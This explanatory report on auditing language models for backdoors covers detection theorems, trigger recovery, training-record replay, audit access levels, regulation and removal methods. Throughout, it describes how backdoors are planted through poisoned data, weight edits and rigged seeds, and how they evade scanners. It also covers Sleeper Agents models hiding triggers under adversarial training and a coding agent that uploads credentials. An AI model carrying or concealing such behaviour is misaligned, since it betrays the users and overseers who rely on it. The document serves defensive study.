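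Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector shouldn't reject a noisy model that behaves exactly like the original. That is a reasonable standard for an automatic detector, but the hospital doesn't have to adopt it. If it has the original, it can subtract the original's weights from the checkpoint's, see the noise, and refuse the checkpoint until someone explains why the noise is there.

Eggen and colleagues built a backdoor by strengthening a direction the network had already learned for telling two classes apart, without adding noise. The attack worked on two widely used types of image model. The researchers conjecture, but do not prove, that it is undetectable, and only to auditors who have no clean model for comparison.

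### No detector for every attack

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, asked whether one detector could catch every backdoor planted through training data. They made the task easier than a real audit by giving the detector the training data and an exact description of clean data. The detector only had to decide whether every example came from the clean source or some came from a different, poisoned one.

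If the number of possible examples is infinite, a detector that must work for every combination of clean and poisoned sources can do no better than a coin toss. If there are K possible examples, an error rate of α requires a training set of at least roughly

√(β·K·ln(1/(2α)))

examples, where β sets how much the clean and poisoned sources may overlap. With β = 0.5 and an error rate of 10%, a table with 20 yes-or-no columns has about a million possible rows, so the training set needs around 1,000. A black-and-white picture of 28 × 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, which raises the minimum to about 10¹¹⁸.

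Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors can still work in specific cases. Their theorem means that a successful detector has to rely on some assumption about the attack. The Microsoft scanner, for example, relies on the assumption that the model has memorised its trigger. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor which attacks its scanner is designed to catch, and be suspicious of a claim that it covers all of them.

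### Learning the trigger back from examples

A theorem in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) favours the auditor. It covers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned data, as most published backdoors in language models do. The attacker labels each input in a set S as triggered or not, then trains the model to give the payload for the triggered inputs and normal answers for the rest.

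The trained model is then a working test for the trigger. To find out whether an input x is triggered, anyone can send it and see whether the payload appears:

h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S gives the payload for x, and 0 otherwise

A defender with another set of labelled inputs, as large as S and from the same source, can run the same training and get an equally good test for the trigger. This fails if the trigger's rule is too hard to learn, as a signature check would be, but then the attacker can't teach it to the model through labels either.

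Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret rule determined which lists were triggers. The easy rule depended on the number in one secret position. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. Both sides trained on samples of the same size, with 10,000 triggered inputs. The table shows accuracy on new lists, where guessing would score 50%.

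| Secret rule | Backdoored model | Defender's copy of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| All 16 numbers combined | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

With the hard rule, the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples, but couldn't apply the rule to new ones.

The hospital would need labelled observations, but it has none before it accepts version 2. Kaneko suggests getting them from red teaming and investigations after an incident, and acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't supply representative triggers by itself. An incident might leave the hospital with two or three triggered requests, whereas the attacker may have used thousands.

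Kaneko also tried to get the observations from the model, using an existing trigger-recovery tool to propose likely triggers and the backdoored model's own responses as labels. This worked for triggers that required up to eight particular strings to appear together, though for three or more strings it took about three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The tool also used the payload, a fixed hostile sentence, to guide its search, so an auditor who doesn't know the payload can't search this way.

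Rerunning the attacker's training also has a cost, which may be affordable for a fine-tuned model, but poison in the pretraining data could require training the whole model again. The theorem also doesn't cover direct edits to the weights or tampering with the random numbers, so it offers little reassurance when the attacker may be the developer.

### Checking each input as it arrives

A buyer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still be able to recognise a triggered input when somebody sends it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

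1. The attacker chooses an honest function f that answers yes or no.
2. A random draw picks the trigger.
3. The attacker replaces f with a function f* that gives a different answer on the trigger, but agrees with f on all except a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with a probability of about 1 − D·ε, up to a constant factor. D is the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible this type of function is. It is the largest number of inputs for which functions of this type can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers.

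To win, the defender trains many new functions, each on a small random sample of the suspect function's answers, and takes their majority answer on the doubtful input. Each sample probably contains no input that the backdoor affects, so most of the new functions learn only the normal behaviour. If the majority answer differs from the suspect function's, the defender rejects the input. Activation matching, described in the previous section, similarly trains a clean model to imitate the suspect.

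Unlike in ordinary testing, rare triggers help the defender here, because a function of limited flexibility can't easily make a single exception, and a very rare one stands out. But a neural network's VC dimension, a measure of this flexibility, grows with its number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

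Christiano and colleagues also prove that an efficient defence exists for any type of function that is efficiently learnable. No efficient defence exists for general computer circuits of reasonable size if attackers can hide the exception with *indistinguishability obfuscation*. This cryptographic technique rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave identically.

The game is also easier for the defender than real life because the trigger is random. A developer who plants a backdoor can choose any trigger, and defence is impossible in general when the attacker chooses the trigger.

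### Protection that doesn't depend on detection

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that buyers need ways to neutralise backdoors without finding them. One proposal is *smoothing*, in which the buyer adds different random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's answers. If the trigger is a small change to the input, larger noise masks it. For example, a bank could randomly vary the amounts on each application by up to $50, so that a trigger in the last few cents would no longer work reliably.

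The bank can use smoothing without access to the weights, and it takes only a few extra queries. But the bank has to know roughly how large the attacker's change can be. Adding more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise the bank adds can prepare a larger change. Smoothing is also hard to apply to the agent that waited for a certain year, because its trigger was a correct date, not a small alteration to a number.

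The other proposal is *verified training*, in which the developer supplies a mathematical proof that it ran an agreed program on agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because a developer can plant the random-feature backdoor by tampering with those alone. The buyer could supply the numbers, the developer could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them together, which makes the result random as long as at least one server is honest.

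Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. A more serious limitation is that the buyer has to specify the training program. This suits a customer who only wants to rent computing power, but the hospital buys a model because it doesn't know how to train one and the developer does. If the developer proved that it had correctly run its own program, the hospital still couldn't tell from the proof whether the program or the data was malicious.

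### Which results apply to today's language models

The white-box proofs for random features and compressing first layers apply only if the random numbers stay exactly as the developer drew them. A language model also starts from random numbers, but training changes nearly all of them, including those in the first layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether an undetectable backdoor in the starting numbers could survive training.

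Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, but they assume that honest developers obfuscate every model before release to protect trade secrets and private data. A backdoored model then looks like any other obfuscated model. For language models, they also assume a suitable way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Bogdanov and colleagues consider these constructions far from practical. The open checkpoints that a hospital can download today are not obfuscated in this way, so one that was would stand out.

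A construction closer to practice, by Draguns and colleagues (2024), builds cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient auditor can make this backdoor produce its payload, even with access to the weights, but it isn't fully undetectable. An auditor might therefore find a suspicious structure in a language model and never be able to show what it does. The hospital can still refuse the checkpoint on that evidence, as the bank could with the signature check.

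The limit on black-box audits applies more directly. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their result on signature-based backdoors for classifiers, but the method requires only a model that can check a signature, and the work by Draguns and colleagues suggests that transformers can perform such cryptographic calculations. If the hospital can reach version 2 only through an online service, it cannot rule out a backdoor of this kind, however many prompts it tries.

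The theorem by Pichler and colleagues also applies to language models, since the number of possible documents is practically unlimited. It implies that no single detector can catch every way of poisoning a model's training data, even if the auditor can read the data.

No theorem rules out a good detector for a particular kind of backdoor in an ordinary language model whose weights are available, and Kaneko's result gives some hope of detecting backdoors planted through labels. The detectors in the previous section failed because of their own limitations, so better ones are worth developing. Until those exist, a clean report on version 2 is evidence only against the kinds of backdoor that the auditor's methods have caught in other models.

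## Checking how the model was made, and who checks

An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in version 2's weights can still examine how the developer made them. A backdoor can come from a document, a training step, a rigged starting number or a late edit, and each of these can leave a record. But the developer keeps the records, so the auditor needs ways to test them.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains why repeating the whole training run to see whether it produces version 2 is unworkable. Developers would probably refuse to reveal their data and settings, the rerun would cost as much as the original, and a dishonest developer might be able to write a false training history that ends in the same weights. Later methods therefore repeat only a small part of the training.

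### The training transcript

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes *proof of training data*, in which a developer convinces an outsider that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. The developer hands over a *training transcript*, which contains the data in order of use, the code and settings, and checkpoints saved during training. Developers of large models routinely save such checkpoints, so the hospital can ask for a transcript even though version 2 is already finished.

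The auditor first lists every dataset with its source, its hash and the stage of training that used it. The auditor then screens the data by searching for repeated phrases or using a language model to rate it, as in the secret-loyalty study. Outsiders may notice things the developer missed. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites audits that found overlooked hateful and child-abuse material in widely used datasets. Screening still misses poisoned data that looks harmless, and the list omits any data the developer doesn't disclose.

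The checkpoints offer a way to test the inventory. Choi and colleagues found that a language model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and that this advantage then fades. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, they measure

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out passages − loss on d

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Suppose held-out passages have an average loss of 3.2 at both checkpoint 8 and checkpoint 9. If a batch of declared training passages averages 3.2 at checkpoint 8 and 2.9 at checkpoint 9, M rises from 0 to 0.3, which suggests that the developer did train on them between the two.

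Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% of the computing power used for the original training. It can expose a developer who skipped some of the declared data or joined checkpoints from two different runs, but it can't detect undeclared data, because the auditor has no copy of that data to test.

### Rerunning a segment

To look for undeclared data, the auditor loads one checkpoint, trains on the declared data up to the next one, and compares the result with the developer's. If W₁ and W₂ are the developer's two checkpoints and Ŵ₂ is the auditor's result, the error is

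‖Ŵ₂ − W₂‖ / [½(‖Ŵ₂ − W₁‖ + ‖W₂ − W₁‖)]

The error is the distance between the two runs' results, divided by the average distance the weights moved in those runs. If the weights moved about 10 units in both runs and the results are 0.2 units apart, the error is 0.02. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is below a chosen tolerance.

A tolerance is necessary because honest reruns rarely match exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. With rounding to three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the small differences build up over thousands of steps.

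Choi and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They could detect undeclared program code equal to 5% of one segment's data. The 250 poisoned documents described earlier were a far smaller share of the training text, and their effect could easily fall within the tolerance. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet spot inserted backdoors or small edits to the weights. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training data isn't known in advance. Reinforcement learning is an important part of many current models' training, and developers commonly use it to train agents.

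### Making reruns match exactly

If honest reruns matched to the last bit, the auditor could set the tolerance to zero, and even one undeclared document would normally show up. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies this approach for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company trains in a deterministic mode, which always gives the same result on the same type of machine. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 replayed steps matched. The deterministic mode and record-keeping made training a 7-billion-weight model 13% to 50% slower, with the largest slowdown for long texts. The auditor also needs the same type of chip and the same software as the company.

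*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for matching hardware. The team's software adds numbers in a fixed order on every chip and treats extremely small ones as zero, which eliminates the kind of difference CertiK used as a trigger. They used it to train a model with 1.6 billion weights, then released all the pretraining data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer. Replaying the whole run on one machine is impractical, so they propose that many independent auditors each certify a few steps.

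Training this way cost about five times as much as using ordinary optimised software. Partly for that reason, Open-1B trained on a tenth as much text as a comparable open model and scores lower on benchmarks. Few commercial developers are likely to accept these drawbacks. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) works from the auditor's side instead, reproducing a graphics chip's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. This could spare the auditor from buying the developer's hardware, although matrix multiplication is only one part of training.

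Exact replay would stop a developer from hiding poisoned documents by leaving them out of a data audit, because the training steps that used them would not replay correctly. If the developer declared the documents, replay would not reveal them, since they replay as well as any others, and Xia and colleagues put such data outside their system's scope. The auditor could still search the declared data for them, so the hospital would need both replay and screening.

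### Choosing which steps to replay

In ReplayAudit, the company first seals its records by committing to their hashes. Only then does a random draw select the steps to check, so the company can't rewrite the records of those steps. If k of N steps are bad and the auditor selects s of them, the chance of selecting at least one bad step is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 10 checks in a run of 200 steps, the chance is 5% for one bad step, 23% for five and 41% for ten. For a single bad step, it is simply s/N, so a 95% chance would require checking 190 of the 200 steps.

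The auditor's real odds are somewhat better because the auditor has to start from a saved checkpoint and replay every step up to the selected one. With a checkpoint every five steps, 10 random checks had a 55% chance of replaying at least one of five bad steps.

Xia and colleagues also tried to pick out suspicious training steps from the company's own reports of the loss and the size of each weight change. In tests on a 7-billion-weight model, the most unusual 15% of steps included nine of the 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only one of the 15 in which the company had skipped the update. Neither fault is a backdoor, so these tests don't show whether a poisoned step would stand out.

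For a small fine-tune, an auditor may not need to sample training steps. One of the 100-step runs took about six minutes on a single graphics card, so an auditor could repeat all of it. For a large model, it makes sense to replay as much of the final stages as possible, because a backdoor planted then is least likely to fade, along with a random sample of earlier steps.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) spread the checking over the whole training run. Their software records a hash of the data used in each update and a "sketch" (a much smaller numerical summary) of the weights before and after it. Each entry depends on the previous one, so if someone alters an old entry, the later ones no longer match. The software also replays a random 1% of updates during training. For a model with 2 billion weights, it slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19.

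The method almost always caught undeclared data in the amounts that known poisoning attacks use, including additions that Choi and colleagues' memorisation test misses. However, Liu and Sharma spread the extra data evenly over the run, and data concentrated in fewer updates would be harder to catch. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, the chance of catching at least one bad update is 92% when there are 250 bad updates, but only 1% when there is one.

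The record also relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour. That assumption may be good enough for their main aim, which is to make academic research easier to trust, but it is much riskier when a company controls the machines and wants to hide a backdoor. Liu and Sharma say a cryptographic proof could replace the program, but such proofs are usually too slow. One earlier system needed up to a second per update for a model with just 10 million weights.

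### Setting the random seed with an outsider

Choi and colleagues calculate the seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data, from the dataset itself:

seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁, d₂ and so on are the training examples, ∘ means joining the results end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. Changing one letter in one document produces a completely different seed, which makes it very hard for the developer to train on one dataset and then find a more innocent-looking one that fits the same checkpoints.

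The developer can still try about 4.3 billion values of r. An outsider could prevent this by choosing r after the developer has committed to the dataset's hash. The auditor would then recompute the starting weights from the seed, which would reveal tampering like that in the random-number constructions described earlier. These steps take almost no effort, but they don't protect against poisoned data or later edits. The outsider also has to choose r before training, so the hospital can ask for this only from version 3 onwards.

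### From the last training step to the released file

Even a perfect training record may describe a different file from the one the hospital downloads, because the developer may average several checkpoints, quantize the weights or edit them directly after the last training step. The auditor should subtract the last logged checkpoint from the release and ask the developer to explain any difference. If the developer says it averaged three checkpoints, the auditor can repeat the calculation. A Lazarus edit would show up as unexplained changes to a few neurons.

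This comparison is quick once the auditor has both files. It misses any edit made before the last logged checkpoint. Only replaying the training steps around such an edit could reveal it.

The auditor then calculates a hash of the files it examined and signs it. Before installing version 2, the hospital checks the signature and calculates the hash of its own copy. If the hashes match, the hospital has the same files the auditor examined. The hash should cover the chat template and settings as well as the weights, because the attacker in the Hugging Face malware case altered a template. Signing takes very little effort, but a quantized copy needs its own audit and signature, and identical files can still behave differently on different chips.

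A reference model needs the same protection. Hurtado (2026) built an audit that compares a checkpoint with a reference to see whether someone has removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests (*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*). It worked well on 94 public checkpoints (AUC 0.95). But when Hurtado used already altered models as references, both altered checkpoints in the test passed. If an uploader supplies the suspect checkpoint as its own reference, the difference is zero and the audit always passes it.

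Hurtado concludes that the reference needs either a hash signed by its publisher or a record of its origin backed by secure hardware. A signed hash can prove to the hospital that "version 1" is the file the developer released, but not that the file was free of backdoors.

### Whether an online service runs the audited model

A customer of an online service never sees the weights, so it has no file to hash. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the provider prove, for a small random sample of requests, that it ran the agreed model. If the provider cheats on a fraction α of requests and each check catches a dishonest answer with probability q, the number of checks needed is

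N = ln η / ln(1 − αq)

where η is the acceptable chance of missing the cheating. With α = 10%, q = 1% and η = 5%, about 3,000 checks are enough, even for a service that answers billions of requests a day.

A provider that always runs a different checkpoint would be easier to catch, taking about 300 checks. If it switches to a backdoored checkpoint for only one request in a million, the same formula gives about 300 million checks. The method therefore works well for catching a provider that saves money by running a smaller model, but poorly for catching rare substitutions. It also can't reveal a backdoor in the agreed model.

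### How much an outside audit can establish

An outside auditor can carry out these checks only if the developer allows it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced AI companies. Its cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Typical access | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of the model, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
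| 2, moderate | Some internal model access, samples of logs and training data, and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud and undisclosed training runs |
| 3, high | All weights, training data and detailed training records, over several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring systems |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks of software, hardware and staff, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

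Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Both levels are suited to finding ordinary mistakes, and level 2 might expose a rogue employee who left traces in the sampled logs. But level 2 assumes that the company isn't deliberately deceiving its auditor, so protection against a company that plants a backdoor starts at level 3. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

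Even level 1 would be expensive for a single hospital group. Customers who use the same checkpoint could share an audit and use the signed hash to confirm that it applies to their copy.

### Who pays, who picks the tests and who may publish

Auditors have a conflict of interest if the developer hires and pays them. Brundage and colleagues say that the fee must never depend on the result and that lead auditors should own no direct stake in the company. They also want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on one client. A client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees typically raises concern in other industries. AI auditors may find it hard to stay below those levels because so few companies build frontier models.

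Even under these rules, an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and at level 3 they require the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

They also want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the investigation if they find anything unexpected. The developer should promise not to look at, keep or train on the test inputs without permission. For a backdoor audit, the auditor should also choose which training segments to rerun, and announce the choice only after the developer has sealed its records.

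Deciding what to publish is harder. Most outside assessments currently happen under confidential contracts, and sometimes the public doesn't learn who did the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The company could then publish a summary, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

A summary is enough for the hospital only if it lists what the auditor asked for and didn't get, because a clean result means much less if the developer withheld the fine-tuning data. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should count an unjustified refusal against the company, as auditors in other fields do.

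### Developers' objections

In 2021 Google told EU policymakers that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for black-box access. Queries provide concrete evidence about the system, work for any type of model and carry less risk than deeper access. But the paper treats black-box access as a minimum and examines when an auditor needs more. Backdoors are a strong example of that need, since Casper and colleagues list them among the failures that black-box tests don't reliably find.

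Trade secrets are a more serious objection. A transcript contains the data, code and settings that competitors would most like to see, and leaked weights could help criminals. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room on its premises. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person. Confidentiality agreements would add legal penalties for leaks. Casper and colleagues also argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

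They also suggest giving auditors a mock model and mock data for developing tests, which the developer then runs on the real model and data. This protects secrets well, but it is a poor choice if the developer is the suspect, because the auditor would have to trust the developer to run the tests honestly.

Secure hardware may offer a better compromise. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested a system that protects the developer's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the developer, though so far only on small models that weren't in commercial use. Some information will still be hard to share under any arrangement, because privacy laws protect some datasets and export controls may restrict what foreign auditors can see.

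A developer can reasonably refuse a check because of its cost if it would make training five times as expensive. It is much harder to justify refusing to keep checkpoints, accept an outsider's random number or publish a signed hash.

### What the law and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act sets legal obligations for companies that provide general-purpose models. The European Commission describes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, as a voluntary way to meet them. According to the security industry association ASIS, the code guards against insider threats by requiring companies to check the backgrounds of people who could read or change unreleased weights, train staff to recognise insider threats, isolate models to make it harder for them to copy themselves out, and check training data for signs of tampering.

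The check for tampering is the most relevant to backdoors. But the company does the checking, so it protects better against a rogue employee or a poisoned web page than against the company's own management. The code requires independent evaluators, with the exemptions described earlier.

The safety chapter applies to very few companies. Its drafters assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a standard estimate, Open-1B took about 4 × 10²¹, less than a two-thousandth of the threshold. Many of the small models and adapters that a hospital might download are also far below it.

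artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce the rules by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. These powers could get a regulator the training records that a hospital can't obtain, but they don't amount to a routine backdoor audit before each release.

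The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) names data poisoning as a risk that sets AI apart from ordinary software. This code is voluntary too, although the government intends it to form the basis of a global standard. In the United States, IC3's *AI Data Security* (2025) covers maliciously modified data and weaknesses in the data supply chain. It recommends measures such as access controls, encryption and checks on where data came from and whether anyone has altered it. This advice, if followed, would make it harder for an outsider to plant a backdoor, but it doesn't give customers a right to inspect a developer's records.

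A buyer can still ask for that right in its contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, with stricter terms for health and defence. A hospital group could similarly make its purchase of version 3 conditional on sealed training records, a jointly chosen seed and an auditor the developer didn't select.

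## Deciding when the audit finds nothing

Suppose an auditor runs the Microsoft scanner on version 2 and it flags nothing. The probability that version 2 has a backdoor anyway depends on three numbers: the *prior* π, which is the probability of a backdoor before the scan, the scanner's miss rate m, and its false-positive rate f. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(backdoor, given a clean scan) = πm / [πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

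In its main test, the scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoored models and flagged no clean ones, so its miss rate m is about 0.12 and its false-positive rate f is 0. At a prior of 1 in 1,000, a million models would include 1,000 with a backdoor. The scanner would pass about 122 of those, along with all 999,000 clean models. The risk after a clean scan is therefore 122 in 999,122, or about 1.2 in 10,000.

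That risk is much lower than the original 10 in 10,000, but it applies only to backdoors like those in the test. If the scanner caught only 10% of backdoors with an unfamiliar design, it would pass 900 of the 1,000 backdoored models, and the risk would still be about 9 in 10,000. The 10% is an assumption, but some designs are hard for the scanner to catch. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled the Harry Potter model, and the only related output, a question about a book title, would not have activated the backdoor.

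The table shows the risk per million models for other priors.

| Prior | Before the scan | After a clean scan that catches 88% | After a clean scan that catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1,230 | 9,010 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 122 | 900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1.2 | 9 |

### Where the prior comes from

Nobody has measured how often developers plant backdoors. The lack of a confirmed case in released weights doesn't prove there are none, as Matsuoka warns.

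A count of zero would mean more if auditors had looked thoroughly. If they had examined 3,000 randomly chosen models with a perfect detector and found no backdoors, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 models have one. If the detector caught only 10% of backdoors, the same result would lower that limit only to about 1 in 100. Matsuoka lists a large survey of public checkpoints among the most valuable measurements still to make.

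Until then the prior is a judgement about who could have changed the file and what they would gain. It should be higher for a copy from an unknown republisher than for the developer's signed original. The hospital should write down its prior before the audit, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the result. It should then repeat the calculation with a prior ten times higher. If that changes the decision, the audit hasn't provided enough evidence to decide.

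### How much 41 models can show

The 88% detection rate comes from a small sample. With p = 36/41, n = 41 and z = 1.96, a standard formula for the 95% confidence interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives roughly 74% to 95%. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the risk after a clean scan could therefore be from 0.5 to 2.6 in 10,000.

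The interval accounts only for sampling error. Researchers built all 41 models, and a real attacker who knows how the scanner works can choose a design that it misses. The difference between 1.2 and 9 in 10,000 comes from uncertainty about such attackers, and testing more models of the same kind wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

### When a second method helps

Two scanners that each miss 12% of backdoors would together miss only 1.5% if their misses were independent. The general formula is

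P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If both scanners rely on the model having memorised its trigger, both will miss a backdoor that left no memorised text. The last factor is then close to 1, and the second clean result adds almost no evidence.

A second method is more useful if it relies on a different assumption. Suppose the hospital thinks that a backdoor, if there is one, is equally likely to come from fine-tuning or from a direct edit like Lazarus. If the memorisation scanner catches 88% of fine-tuned backdoors but no edited ones, it misses 56% overall, which leaves a risk of 5.6 in 10,000. A second memorisation scanner could at best lower that to 5 in 10,000. Zeng and colleagues' search for unusual neurons caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints. Even if it caught no fine-tuned backdoors, adding it to the first scanner would lower the risk to about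 1 in 10,000.

More methods also mean more false alarms. Five independent methods with a false-positive rate of 5% each would flag about 23% of honest models.

### Rejecting version 2 or starting from another base

The hospital can reject version 2 even though the audit found nothing, and it should if the stakes are high and the developer withheld important records without a good reason. But rejecting version 2 usually means keeping version 1, which comes from the same developer and was probably accepted on weaker evidence. Rejection achieves more if the reason for doubt is specific to version 2, such as a gap in its training records, or if another supplier has a better-documented model.

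Another option is to fine-tune a trusted base model in-house. This rules out a backdoor in the vendor's fine-tuning or later edits, but not one in the base model. Base models with fully public training records, such as Open-1B, are still much weaker than commercial models.

Further training the suspect model is not a substitute. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this on three coding models with a backdoor that uploads a file of credentials. They first trained each model on examples of solved tasks, as an honest buyer might. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%.

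A rate of 7% is still dangerous. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who put the trigger in ten files the agent reads would have about a 52% chance (1 − 0.93¹⁰) of at least one upload. Zhan and colleagues also found that a supplier who expects further training can make a backdoor survive it much better.

In one of their results, the original 30B model solved 33.7% of tasks on a coding benchmark, while the backdoored version solved 6.7% before any further training. The hospital would have rejected the backdoored version under its one-point rule.

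### Sleeper Agents and its replications

*Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known study of whether training removes backdoors. They planted backdoors in Claude models and then applied the usual safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. The backdoors could survive all three, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which made the backdoors harder to see without removing them.

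*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* later rebuilt the experiment and found mixed results. It used five versions of Llama, of 8 and 70 billion weights, that repeat a hostile sentence when triggered. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from only one of the five. Training on answers in the voice of a pirate fully or mostly removed it from four.

However, when the researchers trained models to stop talking like pirates, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, it disappeared early in training and returned later. The fifth model, one of the smaller ones, lost its backdoor only when they damaged the model badly. But three sleeper agents that other people had built lost their backdoors through ordinary training, with little damage to the models.

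The researchers conclude that robust backdoors may be harder to plant than the 2024 study suggested, which is reassuring if the attacker is careless. But the researchers could see the backdoor disappear and return only because they had the trigger. The hospital doesn't have it, so it couldn't tell whether a backdoor had been removed or only suppressed.

### Newer removal methods

Removal is easiest when the defender knows the trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compare a model's average activations on triggered and ordinary answers. The difference gives a direction b, scaled to length 1, that represents the backdoor. The simplest repair stops each weight matrix W from writing anything in that direction:

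W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

If a neuron adds (3, 4) to the activations and b = (1, 0), the repaired neuron adds (0, 4). In one test, this repair raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points because b overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. The full method, NEEDLE, protects four of those directions and reduced the increase to 5.8 points. NEEDLE eliminated backdoors that insert a secret key into code, but a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests still worked in up to 15.5% of cases.

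After a clean audit, the hospital has no known trigger, so it would need a method that works without one. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) search for a short string that makes the model answer harmful requests. They then weaken the neurons that react most to it, about 0.1% of the total. This method cannot find a backdoor that makes a coding agent steal passwords, because it searches only for strings that produce harmful answers. The researchers also kept a string only if it worked at least 90% as well as the real trigger, and a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't make that comparison.

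In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) plant two backdoors of their own in the suspect model. They train the model to represent the two triggers similarly, which tends to make it represent the unknown backdoor's trigger similarly too. They then train it to answer normally when the known triggers appear. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a similar way of planting and removing a backdoor.

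The table gives average attack success rates in per cent. The last column is for ordinary or safety fine-tuning in the same experiments.

| Study | What the defender knew | Before | After | After fine-tuning instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Gemma 4B | The trigger | 99.5 | 1.7 | 69.3 |
| Kim and colleagues, Qwen 4B | The trigger | 99.1 | 5.0 | 65.4 |
| Li and colleagues, five models | The kind of payload | 65.2 | 2.5 | 22.6 |
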